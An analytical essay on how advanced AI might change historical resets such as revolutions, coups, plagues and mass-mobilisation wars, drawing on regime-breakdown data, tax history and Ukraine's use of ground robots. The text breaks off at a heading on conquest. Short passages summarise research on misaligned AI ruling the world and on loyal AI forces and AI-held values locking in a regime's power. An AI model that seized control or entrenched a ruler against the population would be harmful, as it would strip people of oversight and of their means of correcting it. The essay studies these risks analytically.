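# Which historical resets advanced AI would suppress, preserve or create

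## What historical resets are and why AI might end them

A reset is an event that breaks up an entrenched distribution of wealth, power or values that its holders were trying to keep. Examples include the fall of the western Roman empire, the Black Death, the Russian Revolution and the two world wars. Each struck an entrenched order, a set of rulers, owners and institutions able to maintain its own position over time. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could make resets rare or stop them altogether. They start from the fact that the people at the top of past orders needed labour, taxes, military service and obedience from everyone else. Many resets came about through one of these needs, which AI might remove.

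### Levelling and the replacement of rulers

Resets can cause levelling, a large fall in inequality of income or wealth, and they can replace rulers or institutions. The Russian and Chinese revolutions did both at once, but many other events did only one.

The Black Death reduced inequality in England but left the monarchy in place. Real wages there more than doubled after the plague, as the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel recounts in *The Bloodstained Levelers* (2017). Income gaps in the United States also narrowed dramatically during the Second World War, under its existing constitution. Political systems commonly change without reducing inequality, too. The end of communism replaced Russia's entire political system, and income inequality there doubled. In VICE's *One Recipe for a More Equal World*, Scheidel called the French Revolution "relatively shallow" as a leveller because the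 revolutionaries killed a few thousand rich people but were keen on private property.

Recent uprisings seem to fit this pattern. Mark Beissinger, a political scientist at Princeton, says in Democracy Paradox's *Mark Beissinger on Urban Civic Revolutions* (2022) that revolutions have become more frequent and less violent, but less able to bring about substantive change. They also succeed more often than they used to, according to RevDem's *Mark R. Beissinger* (2022). So revolutions still remove rulers, but may well leave the distribution of wealth intact. Evidence that AI would protect rulers is therefore only weak evidence that it would protect fortunes, and vice versa.

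### Scheidel's four levellers

The best-known account of levelling is Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017, new edition 2025). It covers inequality from the Stone Age to the present and attributes every major reduction on record to one or more of four violent shocks: mass-mobilisation war, transformative revolution, state collapse and lethal pandemic.

Mass-mobilisation war draws a large share of the population into the army and the war economy. In the world wars, governments taxed the highest incomes at rates of up to 90%, controlled wages, rents and dividends, and printed money, causing inflation that later ruined people living off investments. Bombing destroyed factories and housing, while conscription and war industry made unskilled labour scarce. Much of the reduction in inequality outlasted the fighting, because voters and unions were stronger and the state had learned how to tax. Most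 wars did not reduce inequality in this way. In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017), an extract from the book, Scheidel says that a war had to involve the whole of society to do so, and that even the Napoleonic wars and the American Civil War had mixed results.

Revolutions have an equally mixed record of reducing inequality. Communist governments reduced it on a huge scale by expropriating the rich and then setting wages and prices, but premodern peasant revolts usually failed, and civil wars in developing countries tend to widen it. Scheidel told VICE that the communist revolutions also had an effect abroad, because western European governments expanded welfare after 1917 out of fear of communists in their own countries.

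When a state collapses everyone gets poorer, and the rich have the most to lose, since their fortunes rest on the state's protection and on their connections to it. Between 200 BCE and 100 CE the largest reported Roman fortunes grew almost a hundredfold while the empire's population grew tenfold. After the western empire fell, Roman aristocrats ended up living on handouts from the pope, an example from the book that Eaton (2017) repeats in *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?*

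Pandemics reduced inequality by killing workers while leaving land and buildings intact, which made labour expensive and land cheap. The emperor Justinian tried to hold wages down by decree in the sixth century, as did English kings in the fourteenth, but both efforts failed. Once populations recovered, wages fell and wealth concentrated again.

The word "every" in this thesis is open to question. The economic historian Greg Clark objected that Sweden, neutral in the Second World War, saw as large a fall in the income share of its richest 1% as the United States did. Scheidel replies in *The only conquerors of inequality are the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse* (2017) that Sweden had German forces all around it and mobilised fully, with very high taxes and heavy state intervention. This is a good reply about Sweden, but if the war also reduced inequality in neutral countries, hardly any rich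 country remains as a peaceful comparison. Scheidel grants that he cannot disentangle social reform from war in this period. The other candidate for peaceful levelling is Latin America in the 2000s, which Duncan Green of Oxfam put to him in *The Great Leveller* (2017). Scheidel regards the fall there as real but modest. The evidence supports the claim that large levelling without violence has no clear precedent, but it doesn't show that such levelling is impossible.

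### What had already receded by 2017

Scheidel ended his book by predicting, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with AI, that the four levellers, which "currently lie dormant", are unlikely to return in the foreseeable future.

In Green's summary of the book, weapons have become so lethal that a future war would either wipe out humanity or stay confined. Scheidel expected future wars to be quick and high-tech, without mass conscription, though he said an all-out thermonuclear war might still reset the distribution of resources. He thought communist-style revolution had lost its appeal and governments had grown more resilient in most of the world, though perhaps not in sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East. He saw genetics and better monitoring as defenses against plague. But he told Eaton that severe climate change could indirectly bring back mass warfare, revolution, state collapse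 and plague.

This is the baseline for any claim about AI. By 2026, nuclear weapons had already largely ended wars like those of 1914–1945, and medicine had largely ended plague, so AI would deserve little credit for ending either. AI could, however, make these changes permanent. Otherwise, the dormant forces could return if a new redistributive ideology found followers or a rich state weakened. The forecast also covers only levelling. Coups, uprisings and successions never went dormant, so AI has more room to change how rulers lose power than how large fortunes shrink.

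Scheidel has suggested that automation could stop a plague from reducing inequality. If a great plague struck a modern economy, he said in Quartz's *How to reduce inequality*, "you'd build more robots", and inequality might rise in the long run.

### The argument that AGI would go further

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that AGI could end political instability. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction would count, and so might a shift after which society keeps changing, but only within a narrow range.

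They argue that an institution could record its values digitally as whole artificial minds that can judge new situations, and keep error-corrected copies in many places so that no local accident destroys them. It could assign all its work to AI systems built to hold those values. To check whether systems that had been working for years had drifted from those values, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind and have it examine them. If the institution also had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

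Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the storage and defence are solid but are less sure about keeping AI systems loyal. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen goal, which is the alignment problem. If developers never solve it but keep building more capable systems, they think misaligned AI could end up ruling the world. That would be a new kind of reset rather than a return to the old pattern of history.

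They then take four things that brought down governments in the past and ask whether each would persist.

- Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. It would cease if the world became highly unified, for instance under a world government.
- Ageing and death force a succession on every dictatorship. Medicine might end human ageing, and AI systems don't age at all.
- New technology has often favoured new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. A coalition that already dominated everyone else would be hard to overturn with any invention.
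- Internal rebellion succeeds either because soldiers and police join it or stand aside, or because the rebels can win even against them. Loyal AI forces would rule out the defection, and a wide enough gap in power would rule out the victory.

These four do not all need the same thing. A ruler with loyal machines and hostile neighbours has dealt with defection but could still be invaded. AI changes loyalty most directly. No regime can be sure that its human supporters will never waver, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI supporters.

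In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that rulers could lock in their power without having a perfect system at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to keep power for 10 years. They could use those years to secure their rule for the next 20, and those 20 to secure it for the next 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

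If each of MacAskill's stages lasts twice as long as the one before, an order has a much better chance of lasting for millennia. The hazard rate of an order is the chance that, having lasted until now, it ends in the next year. Suppose a government's hazard rate stays constant, giving it a 90% chance of surviving each decade. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is effectively zero. Now suppose it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage instead, with the first stage lasting a decade and each later one doubling in length. Ten stages add up to 10,230 years, and the government survives them all with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The 90% is only an illustration, since MacAskill gives no figure. The argument depends on each period in power helping the government secure a longer one. Past dynasties had every reason to want this but couldn't achieve it, so AI would have to supply means that they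 lacked.

### Feasibility and doubt

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are mostly arguing that a stable institution of the kind they describe is feasible, not that it is likely. Even if one is possible, nobody might build it, or the major powers might fail to agree on it. MacAskill goes further and calls extremely persistent effects from events in our lifetimes reasonably likely, partly because people in power have so often tried to entrench themselves. But that history is much stronger evidence that people in power often want to entrench themselves than that they often can.

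Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. He accepts that technology could remove ageing, generational turnover and natural disasters as sources of change. He thinks competition between societies is much less likely to go away, because governments with very advanced technology could still attack each other. It might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of a several-century lead, if the great powers divided up territory by treaty, or if defending territory became much easier than taking it (defence dominance). Karnofsky describes himself as "far from confident" about all this. He also notes that endless competition could itself be predictable if it always favoured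 the most aggressive and hardest-working.

Much of the dispute concerns millions or billions of years, but what happens to resets depends on much shorter periods. A regime that AI protected for 150 years would have avoided several successions and perhaps a revolution or two without locking anything in permanently. Protecting a regime for that long wouldn't require perfect error correction. Karnofsky's point about competition still fully applies, though, because the regime could lose a war in that time.

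### The dependency test and the three conditions

We can judge a particular reset by asking which dependence on humans it worked through and whether AI removes that dependence. This idea comes largely from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that states serve their citizens in large part because they need them. Citizens supply labour, taxes and soldiers, and members of the security forces can refuse orders. Oil states are the closest existing evidence. A government funded by oil revenue can rely less on taxpayers, buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and become more independent of everyone else. The parallel is partial because even an oil state needs human police.

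Not everyone accepts forecasts built on this reasoning. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls gradual scenarios of AI-driven disempowerment "rather unlikely" and singles out one in which people hand decisions over to AI systems and never challenge them. This suggests people may resist the loss of a dependency. The test still applies, because it concerns only what would follow if the dependency were lost.

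It also leads to different answers for different events. Plague raised wages because employers needed the surviving workers, so either better medicine or enough automation would prevent the wage rise. Conquest would still replace rulers if the invading army consisted of machines. AI may suppress a kind of reset by making it much rarer, preserve it by leaving it about as likely as before, or create a kind that did not exist.

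Which verdict is right depends heavily on how capable the AI is and who controls it. With the AI available in December 2026, states still depend on people. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries trust unmanned systems too much and that major wars will still require large numbers of people. *The future of war is the future of society*, from the blog Noahpinion, describes how the supply of skilled pilots limits the number of drones. It expects autonomy to remove that limit, and reports that Ukraine has already experimented with autonomous swarms.

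A government with AI that could replace most workers and soldiers could in principle collect its revenue and keep order with little human help. Most of the strong claims about coups, uprisings and wages assume AI roughly this capable. But rival states would have the same AI and could still defeat that government. The possibility of foreign defeat would disappear only if the AI belonged to a hegemon, a single state, coalition or company with uncontested military and economic power.

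## How regimes have ended and what removing one cause would change

Foreign powers have brought down few dictatorships since the Second World War. Coups and elections have each brought down many more. To judge how much longer rulers would last if AI protected them from some of these threats, we need to know how often each threat has ended a regime and whether removing it would make the others more likely to do so.

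### How autocracies ended after 1945

In *New Data Set*, the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the basic rules, formal and informal, that determine which group its leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlive its leader. Egypt's regime continued after Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat, because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same ruling group. In Iran, a new regime began when clerics replaced the Shah in 1979.

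Only about 45% of leadership changes in these autocracies ended the regime. More than half of those regimes were replaced by another autocracy, as in Iran, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Replacing one autocracy with another can still be a reset. When Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in Uganda in 1971, power passed from a civilian party to an army officer and from one ethnic group to another. But we can learn little about levelling from such cases, because the data cover who ruled but not who owned what.

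In *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), a chapter of their book *How Dictatorships Work*, the same researchers break down the endings by type.

| How the regime ended | Share of endings, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|
| Coup | 35% |
| Election | 26% |
| Popular uprising | 17% |
| Insurgency | 8% |
| Rule change by insiders | 8% |
| Foreign imposition | 4% |
| Dissolution of the state | 2% |

Coups rank first, probably because they need the fewest people and those people are armed. Muammar al-Qaddafi took over Libya in 1969 with a few allies and 48 rounds of ammunition, as the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse recounts in a review of the book, Majalla's *Paths to Power*. In some of the elections in the table, a ruling party expected to win and lost. In the others, a dictatorship, usually a military one, had already agreed to step down and was arranging its succession. Better forecasting might stop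 a dictator from calling an election he would lose, but it would do little to keep officers in power if they wanted to leave.

Grzymala-Busse also objects that the data stop in 2010, just as elected leaders in several countries began to weaken courts, the press and other checks on their power. A count of fallen autocracies misses this slow entrenchment because it involves no dramatic event.

Coups have become a less common way for dictators to lose power, and revolts a more common one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended to 2012 the political scientist Milan Svolik's data on how individual dictators left office. In the 1960s and 1970s, military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost power. By the last decade of the data, they removed fewer than 10%. The share who left amid a revolt tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%, and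 reached a quarter in 2010–2012, the years of the Arab Spring. So for most of this period, a dictator's own officers were a much greater threat to him than a popular revolt.

### Two centuries of breakdowns

Sixty-five years is a short and unusual stretch of history. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies, in 197 states, colonies and semi-autonomous territories. It sorts their endings into 14 types. The most common was a change guided by the rulers themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Military coups were almost as common, and coups rank first if palace coups and other non-military coups are included.

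Regime breakdowns have come in waves. From 1880 until the First World War, between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year. About 20% did in 1848, when revolution spread across Europe, and the rate came close to that in the years just after each world war. Coups were frequent in the 1840s and 1850s, again in the 1930s, and most of all in the 1960s and 1970s. They have declined recently, but they had also declined before, and those earlier declines reversed without any change in who carried weapons.

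How long regimes last depends partly on how large a change counts as an ending. For the countries and years that both projects cover, Geddes, Wright and Frantz count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. In Iran, for example, Geddes, Wright and Frantz treat the monarchy from 1925 to 1979 as one regime. Djuve and colleagues split it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, and count the few weeks of confusion after the Shah fled as a separate regime. The Geddes, Wright and Frantz count is closer to what we mean by a reset, since many of the extra breakdowns that Djuve and colleagues include left much the same people in charge.

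### The arithmetic of removing a cause

Suppose a regime faces several independent dangers, with yearly hazard rates h₁, h₂ and so on. If each is small, the chance that any of them ends the regime in a given year is very nearly their sum:

H = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …

If H stays the same from year to year, the regime's expected remaining life is 1/H years.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A regime has a 2% chance each year of falling to a coup, and a 1% chance each of falling to an uprising, an invasion or a failed succession. The total is 5% a year, so the regime would last another 20 years on average. If surveillance made uprisings impossible, the total would fall to 4% and the average would rise to 25 years. If AI also ended coups and failed successions, only the 1% chance of invasion would remain, and the average would be 100 years. The regime's chance of surviving a century would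 be under 1% with all four dangers, under 2% without uprisings, and about 37% with only invasion left.

Removing one famous cause therefore changes little unless most of the others are also removed. Cutting a regime's annual risk of ending by one percentage point adds 5 years to its expected life if the total risk was 5%, but 50 years if it was 2%.

We can estimate this roughly with the real shares. Geddes and colleagues found that the median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. If the hazard is constant, a regime has about a 5% chance of ending each year and lasts about 20 years on average. Under these assumptions, a cause that accounts for a share s of past endings accounts for the same share of the total hazard, so removing it multiplies expected life by 1/(1 − s).

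| Causes removed | Share of endings removed | Expected life of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 years |
| Uprisings | 17% | 24 years |
| Coups | 35% | 31 years |
| Coups, uprisings and insurgencies | 60% | 50 years |
| Everything except foreign imposition | 96% | 500 years |

Loyal AI forces would most directly prevent regimes from ending through coups, uprisings and insurgencies. Without those three causes, the average autocracy would last two and a half times as long. That would be a big change for the people living under it, but far from lock-in.

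The 500-year figure is much less reliable because it rests on a handful of cases from a period when conquest was rare. Djuve and colleagues found that wars between states ended far more regimes around the Napoleonic wars and in the mid-twentieth century than in most other periods. The 20-year starting point is also an average over very different regimes. About 13% of military dictatorships ended in a given year, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

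### Causes that depend on each other

The table assumes that elections would keep ending dictatorships at the same rate if coups and uprisings stopped. This is doubtful, because many rulers may hold elections or share power only because they fear something worse. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the public is the greater threat to them, and tighten control when the elite is. A ruler with nothing to fear from the public would have less reason to liberalise.

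If elections and insider rule changes disappeared along with coups, uprisings and insurgencies, only 6% of past endings would remain, and a regime's expected life would be about 330 years instead of 50. Most of the disagreement about how far loyal AI forces would entrench a dictatorship could be about whether elections and insider rule changes would still end regimes.

*Democracy by Mistake* (2020) provides some evidence against the higher figure. It examines every democratisation since 1800 and concludes that theories in which rulers deliberately chose to give up power can explain at most about a third of them. It attributes most of the others to rulers' errors. If so, many transitions weren't calculated concessions to a threat, and removing the threat wouldn't necessarily prevent them. But some errors matter only because there is a threat. Ignoring popular unrest, for example, is a fatal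 mistake only if the unrest can overthrow the ruler. AI advisers might also help rulers make fewer mistakes, although a dictator who ignores human advice could ignore AI advice too.

War is another cause that acts through other causes. After Argentina lost the Falklands war in 1982 and huge protests broke out, the military junta replaced General Galtieri with General Bignone, oversaw competitive elections in 1983 and handed over to civilians. A count based on the final event would attribute this to an election, although the lost war was a major cause. Djuve and colleagues partly address this by recording the most important process behind each breakdown and all the others that contributed. War's real share of breakdowns must be larger than the 4% attributed to foreign imposition.

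Even if wars continue, they may not end regimes in all the ways they have before. If a defeat topples a government only when its army then turns on it, a government with an army of loyal machines would survive defeats that used to bring governments down. Only a victor willing to march on the capital could remove it.

Some conditions raise several hazards at once. Djuve and colleagues found that poor countries, countries with slow or negative growth, and regimes partway between democracy and autocracy were all more likely to see a breakdown. These are correlations, and they are stronger in some periods than others. Still, if AI made a country much richer, it might stabilise the government even without robot soldiers. A badly managed transition that caused a slump could destabilise it.

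### What happens when one route closes

According to *Why Dictatorships Fall*, people who want to remove a dictator pick the method that has the best chance of success and the mildest consequences if it fails. Blocking one method may therefore push them towards another. Between 1946 and 2010, dictatorships without contested elections had 14 coup attempts per 100 years of rule, while those that let the opposition compete had 9.6. The difference fits the idea that some would-be plotters run for office when they can, though the two kinds of dictatorship also differ in other ways.

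Rulers who personally concentrate power show a similar pattern. They protect themselves from their inner circle, and are removed less often by insiders but more often by outsiders. Those outsiders usually want to end the regime, not just replace the ruler. Protection from coups can thus replace a series of small changes with a rarer, larger one.

Removing one cause of regime collapse has less effect if other causes partly replace it. In the invented example, suppose uprisings became impossible but half of their 1% hazard moved to coups and invasions. The total hazard would be 4.5%, and expected life would rise from 20 years to about 22 instead of 25.

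Part of the rise in revolts that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe is arithmetical, rather than a substitution of revolts for coups. When coups become rarer, every other kind of exit makes up a larger share of the total, even if it happens no more often. If coups fell from half of all exits to a tenth and nothing else changed, the share of revolts would rise from 4% to about 7%. The observed 12% suggests that revolts also became more common relative to other exits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute much of this to social media, which made it easier for people to show their discontent and find others who shared it, and to older means of spreading the word. They don't show that would-be coup plotters turned to revolt.

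Substitution also requires that opponents have another way to remove the regime. If only coups are prevented, they can still turn to uprisings and insurgencies. A fully automated and loyal security force could prevent all three, leaving elections, foreign help or an attack on the AI systems. The historical evidence of substitution is therefore a good reason to doubt that suppressing a single cause would entrench a regime, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could entrench one.

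### Hazards that change with age

The formula also assumes that a regime is no more likely to fall in its hundredth year than in its first. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested something close to this by using methods from the study of human mortality to analyse how long 324 premodern states lasted, across five millennia. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, so a few states lasted far longer than the rest. The pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China, where dynasties seldom lasted more than 300 years.

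A rising hazard makes young states look safer than they are. A new state with a constant 0.2% yearly chance of ending could expect to last 500 years. If that chance instead climbs steadily to 1% by year 200 and stays there, the state's expected life is only about 160 years. These figures are invented too, but whenever the hazard rises with age, assuming it will stay at its early level overestimates how long a state will last. A government that seems secure in its first decades of using AI might not stay secure.

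MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires a regime's risk of ending to keep falling as it gets older. Premodern states don't show this pattern on average. Even the levelling-off of their risk may overstate how well old states held up, because the weakest had already ended by then. Many of these states outlived several governments, so their risk can't simply be applied to a modern dictatorship. But they suggest that age alone did not make past rulers increasingly secure, and that AI would have to provide that security.

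The archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that whether they bring down a society depends on its internal condition. If he is right, protecting a fragile state from one trigger may only delay its collapse until the next one. AI would prolong it much more by making it less fragile, or by letting its rulers survive without the parts that had become fragile.

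## Wars of mass mobilisation, wars of conquest and automated armies

War has broken up entrenched orders from inside and outside. A government that needs millions of soldiers has to offer its people something in return, and in the twentieth century this often meant taxing the rich heavily and extending the vote to more people. A foreign army can remove a government regardless of what that government has promised its people. Automation affects these two routes differently, because soldiers have bargaining power only while they are scarce, whereas conquest depends on which side is stronger.

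### How armies grew and shrank

Before the railway, no state could keep an army of millions in the field. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but their food and ammunition had to be hauled there, so most armies lived off the land they crossed. Napoleon's troops moved fast, partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Railways removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command much larger forces.

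*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tested this explanation on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using data covering 443 country-years of war.

| Century | Average wartime army | Average share of population in the army | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 19.0% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
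| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

Armies grew in every century, but the average share of the population serving in them didn't rise until the twentieth, when it doubled. Nineteen of the twenty highest shares come from that century. The exception is Sweden in 1632, which relied heavily on foreign troops.

The researchers then looked for dates when armies changed size. After 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a campaign, wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population mobilised was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became effective, the share fell by 2.0 points. The researchers found no clear jump after 1789. This is evidence against the common view that the French Revolution created the mass army by inventing the "nation in arms".

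They also found that each additional thousand kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. The main explanation probably isn't that states wanting big armies built more railways, because governments that expected war mostly nationalised their railways instead of laying more track.

It is harder to say why armies shrank. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the results are similar when the regressions use nuclear weapons in place of cruise missiles. Precision weapons may have made mass armies unnecessary, or nuclear weapons may have made the wars that needed them too dangerous to fight. Better drones should shrink armies further if precision weapons were the cause, but if nuclear weapons were, mass armies could return in any long war where neither side uses nuclear weapons.

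### What governments paid for soldiers

During the First World War, the countries that mobilised on a large scale sharply raised income tax on the rich. Their average top rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920, while in comparable countries that did not mobilise it rose from 10% to 17%. The legal scholar Daniel Hemel, in *Taxation as Compensation*, takes these figures from Scheve and Stasavage's book *Taxing the Rich* (2016). The top rate in the United States rose from 7% to 77%, according to figures quoted by Michigan Radio, and in France it rose from 2% in 1915 to 50% in 1919.

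Democracy alone had not produced such rates. In 1900, rich countries where all men could vote had lower top rates on average than those where they could not, and rates did not rise significantly in the decade after a country gave all men the vote. An earlier article by Scheve and Stasavage, *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), found that left-wing governments did not systematically increase progressive taxation by much in peacetime either. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), the economist Juliana Londoño Vélez also attributes progressive taxation to war rather than democracy. She counts a war as one of mass mobilisation if more than 2% of the population served.

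In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the opening chapter of their book, Scheve and Stasavage argue that conscription led to taxes on the rich by changing what people thought was fair. The state was forcing men to fight but was not taking capital in the same way, and the owners of capital were profiting from wartime demand. Taxing them heavily compensated for this unequal treatment. In Britain, the Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Scheve and Stasavage classified speeches about tax fairness in the British parliament and found that the share using compensatory arguments rose from under 6% before the war to 62% during it.

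Hemel is not convinced that arguments about fairness led to higher taxes on the rich. He points out that if young men are risking their lives, everyone at home should arguably pay more, not just the rich. He suggests that ordinary people may have had a stronger bargaining position. Armies needed more young men than the rich could supply, so the rest of the population could demand more in return. Politicians may have described the result as fair afterwards.

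Some evidence favours this view. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If persuasion were enough, elites' resources should matter less. But wealthy elites can also pay for persuasion, so the result isn't conclusive.

Neither explanation easily accounts for how long the high rates lasted. The top American rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam. Scheve and Stasavage think wartime arguments stayed persuasive for some years, while governments paid off war debts and rewarded veterans, and then lost their force. Rates eventually fell in most of their twenty countries even though governments kept growing, so the levelling through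 wartime taxes was large but not permanent.

### The vote as payment

Soldiers may also have won political rights. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research on why democracy arose and how automation might affect it. In one explanation, rulers extended the vote because they needed large armies of willing citizens. A promise to tax the rich after a war is easy to break once the soldiers have gone home, and giving them the vote made it credible by making it harder to break. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Britain, for example, introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918.

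Military automation would remove this reason for sharing power. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce governments' reliance on soldiers well before replacing soldiers entirely, and concludes that granting the vote as compensation for conscription will become obsolete. Automation could also erode a military advantage of democracies, which have tended to win their wars. One explanation is that their soldiers are more motivated, but motivation would matter little in an army of machines. Von Knebel notes that taxpayers might still demand a say in return for funding a war.

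This is a reasonable account of one pressure on democracy, but the review contains no new test of how strong that pressure was. Recent history suggests that losing the pressure is not enough to end democracy. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and America in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. Top tax rates did fall sharply in both, so the rights people won during the era of mass armies seem to have been much more durable than the taxes. However, both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so we can learn little from them about a state that doesn't need its citizens at all.

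### Why the bargain can end while wars continue

A war fought by robots could be as large as the Second World War and still give ordinary people no bargaining power. They had that power in the Second World War because governments needed more soldiers and could get them only by persuading, paying or forcing people who might evade the draft or desert. If robots could do the same job, a government would need more factories, chips, energy and raw materials instead, and by Hemel's logic the owners of those things could charge a high price.

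A government that fights with robots might tax or seize the companies of some very rich people. That would shrink their fortunes, but nothing would oblige the government to share the proceeds with the population. It might also be able to use the same robots against protesters at home.

One argument for taxing the rich would still apply if armies were automated. Scheve and Stasavage's compensatory arguments include the claim that the rich should pay more because they earn excess profits in wartime. This claim could be even more persuasive in an automated war, where a few companies might make nearly everything the army used. If the taxes of 1914–1945 were adopted because people thought them fair, voters might demand them again even without conscription. If they were adopted because the population's military value gave it bargaining power, the argument might be popular and still change little.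 Given Dorr and Shin's result, the bargaining explanation seems somewhat more likely to us, but a population that could still vote would keep some power even without military value.

War also reduced inequality without any demands from soldiers, for example through the bombing and inflation that Scheidel describes. An automated war could do this too. If most wealth consisted of data centres and robot factories, these would be obvious targets, and their owners could lose a great deal. But this kind of levelling makes almost everyone poorer, and it does not strengthen unions or enfranchise new voters who could keep inequality low afterwards.

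Partial automation could weaken the bargain long before armies become fully automated. If a war required 3% of a country's population to serve and machines replaced just over a third of those soldiers, the share serving would fall below Londoño Vélez's 2% threshold for mass mobilisation. She uses that threshold to classify wars, and it is not a known tipping point, but the pressure for compensation presumably weakens as fewer families have someone at the front.

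### What Ukraine shows about soldiers and machines

Some years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Scheve predicted in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that future wars were more likely to rely on drones and professional soldiers than on mass armies. Ukraine is fighting with both drones and a mass army. It is using machines on a far larger scale than in any previous war, but is still severely short of people.

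Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported in February that Ukrainian front-line units often had only 50–60% of the soldiers they were supposed to have. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters were holding 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Around 200,000 troops were absent without leave and about 2 million men were evading mobilisation. In earlier wars of mass mobilisation, a shortage like this would have put great pressure on the government to offer soldiers better terms. Ukraine can instead hand more of its soldiers' work to machines.

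Supply has changed fastest. Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). In November, a battalion commander said robots handled about 80% of front-line logistics in the Third Army Corps (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026). Most of these figures count journeys, so we can't convert them directly into soldiers saved. A robot that carries ammunition still needs people to load it, repair it and often drive it.

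AI is taking over some of the driving of military ground robots. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Troops had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew spent the journey watching for mines and Russian drones. In December, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported a much longer operation in which AI did the driving. These systems still need a crew, but they free soldiers from a tiring and dangerous task and could eventually let one crew run several robots.

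Machines have had more trouble taking and holding ground. In November, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) described an attack in which Russian drones defeated the entire robot force. Axe expects later attempts to do better, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) describes a more successful offensive near the town of Lyman, Operation Vivaldi. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but infantry then rode in on armoured trucks and held the ground.

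Ukraine still needs mass mobilisation, even though its robots do work that would otherwise require more soldiers, but its taxes have not followed the pattern of 1914–1918. In December 2024 it raised its wartime levy on most incomes from 1.5% to 5%, at the same rate for rich and poor. This single case doesn't refute Scheve and Stasavage, because Ukraine receives a lot of foreign money, while earlier belligerents mostly had to raise money at home. But it suggests that needing soldiers no longer guarantees steep taxes on the rich.

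We think AI preserves levelling through mass mobilisation while people still do much of the fighting, but suppresses it once machines can do nearly all military work. This kind of reset was already rare before AI, but during the transition, while AI is spreading unevenly, a long war between large states could still require millions of people and give them bargaining power. After the transition, wars could still destroy fortunes, but they would no longer force rulers to make concessions in return for their population's cooperation.

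### Conquest since 1945

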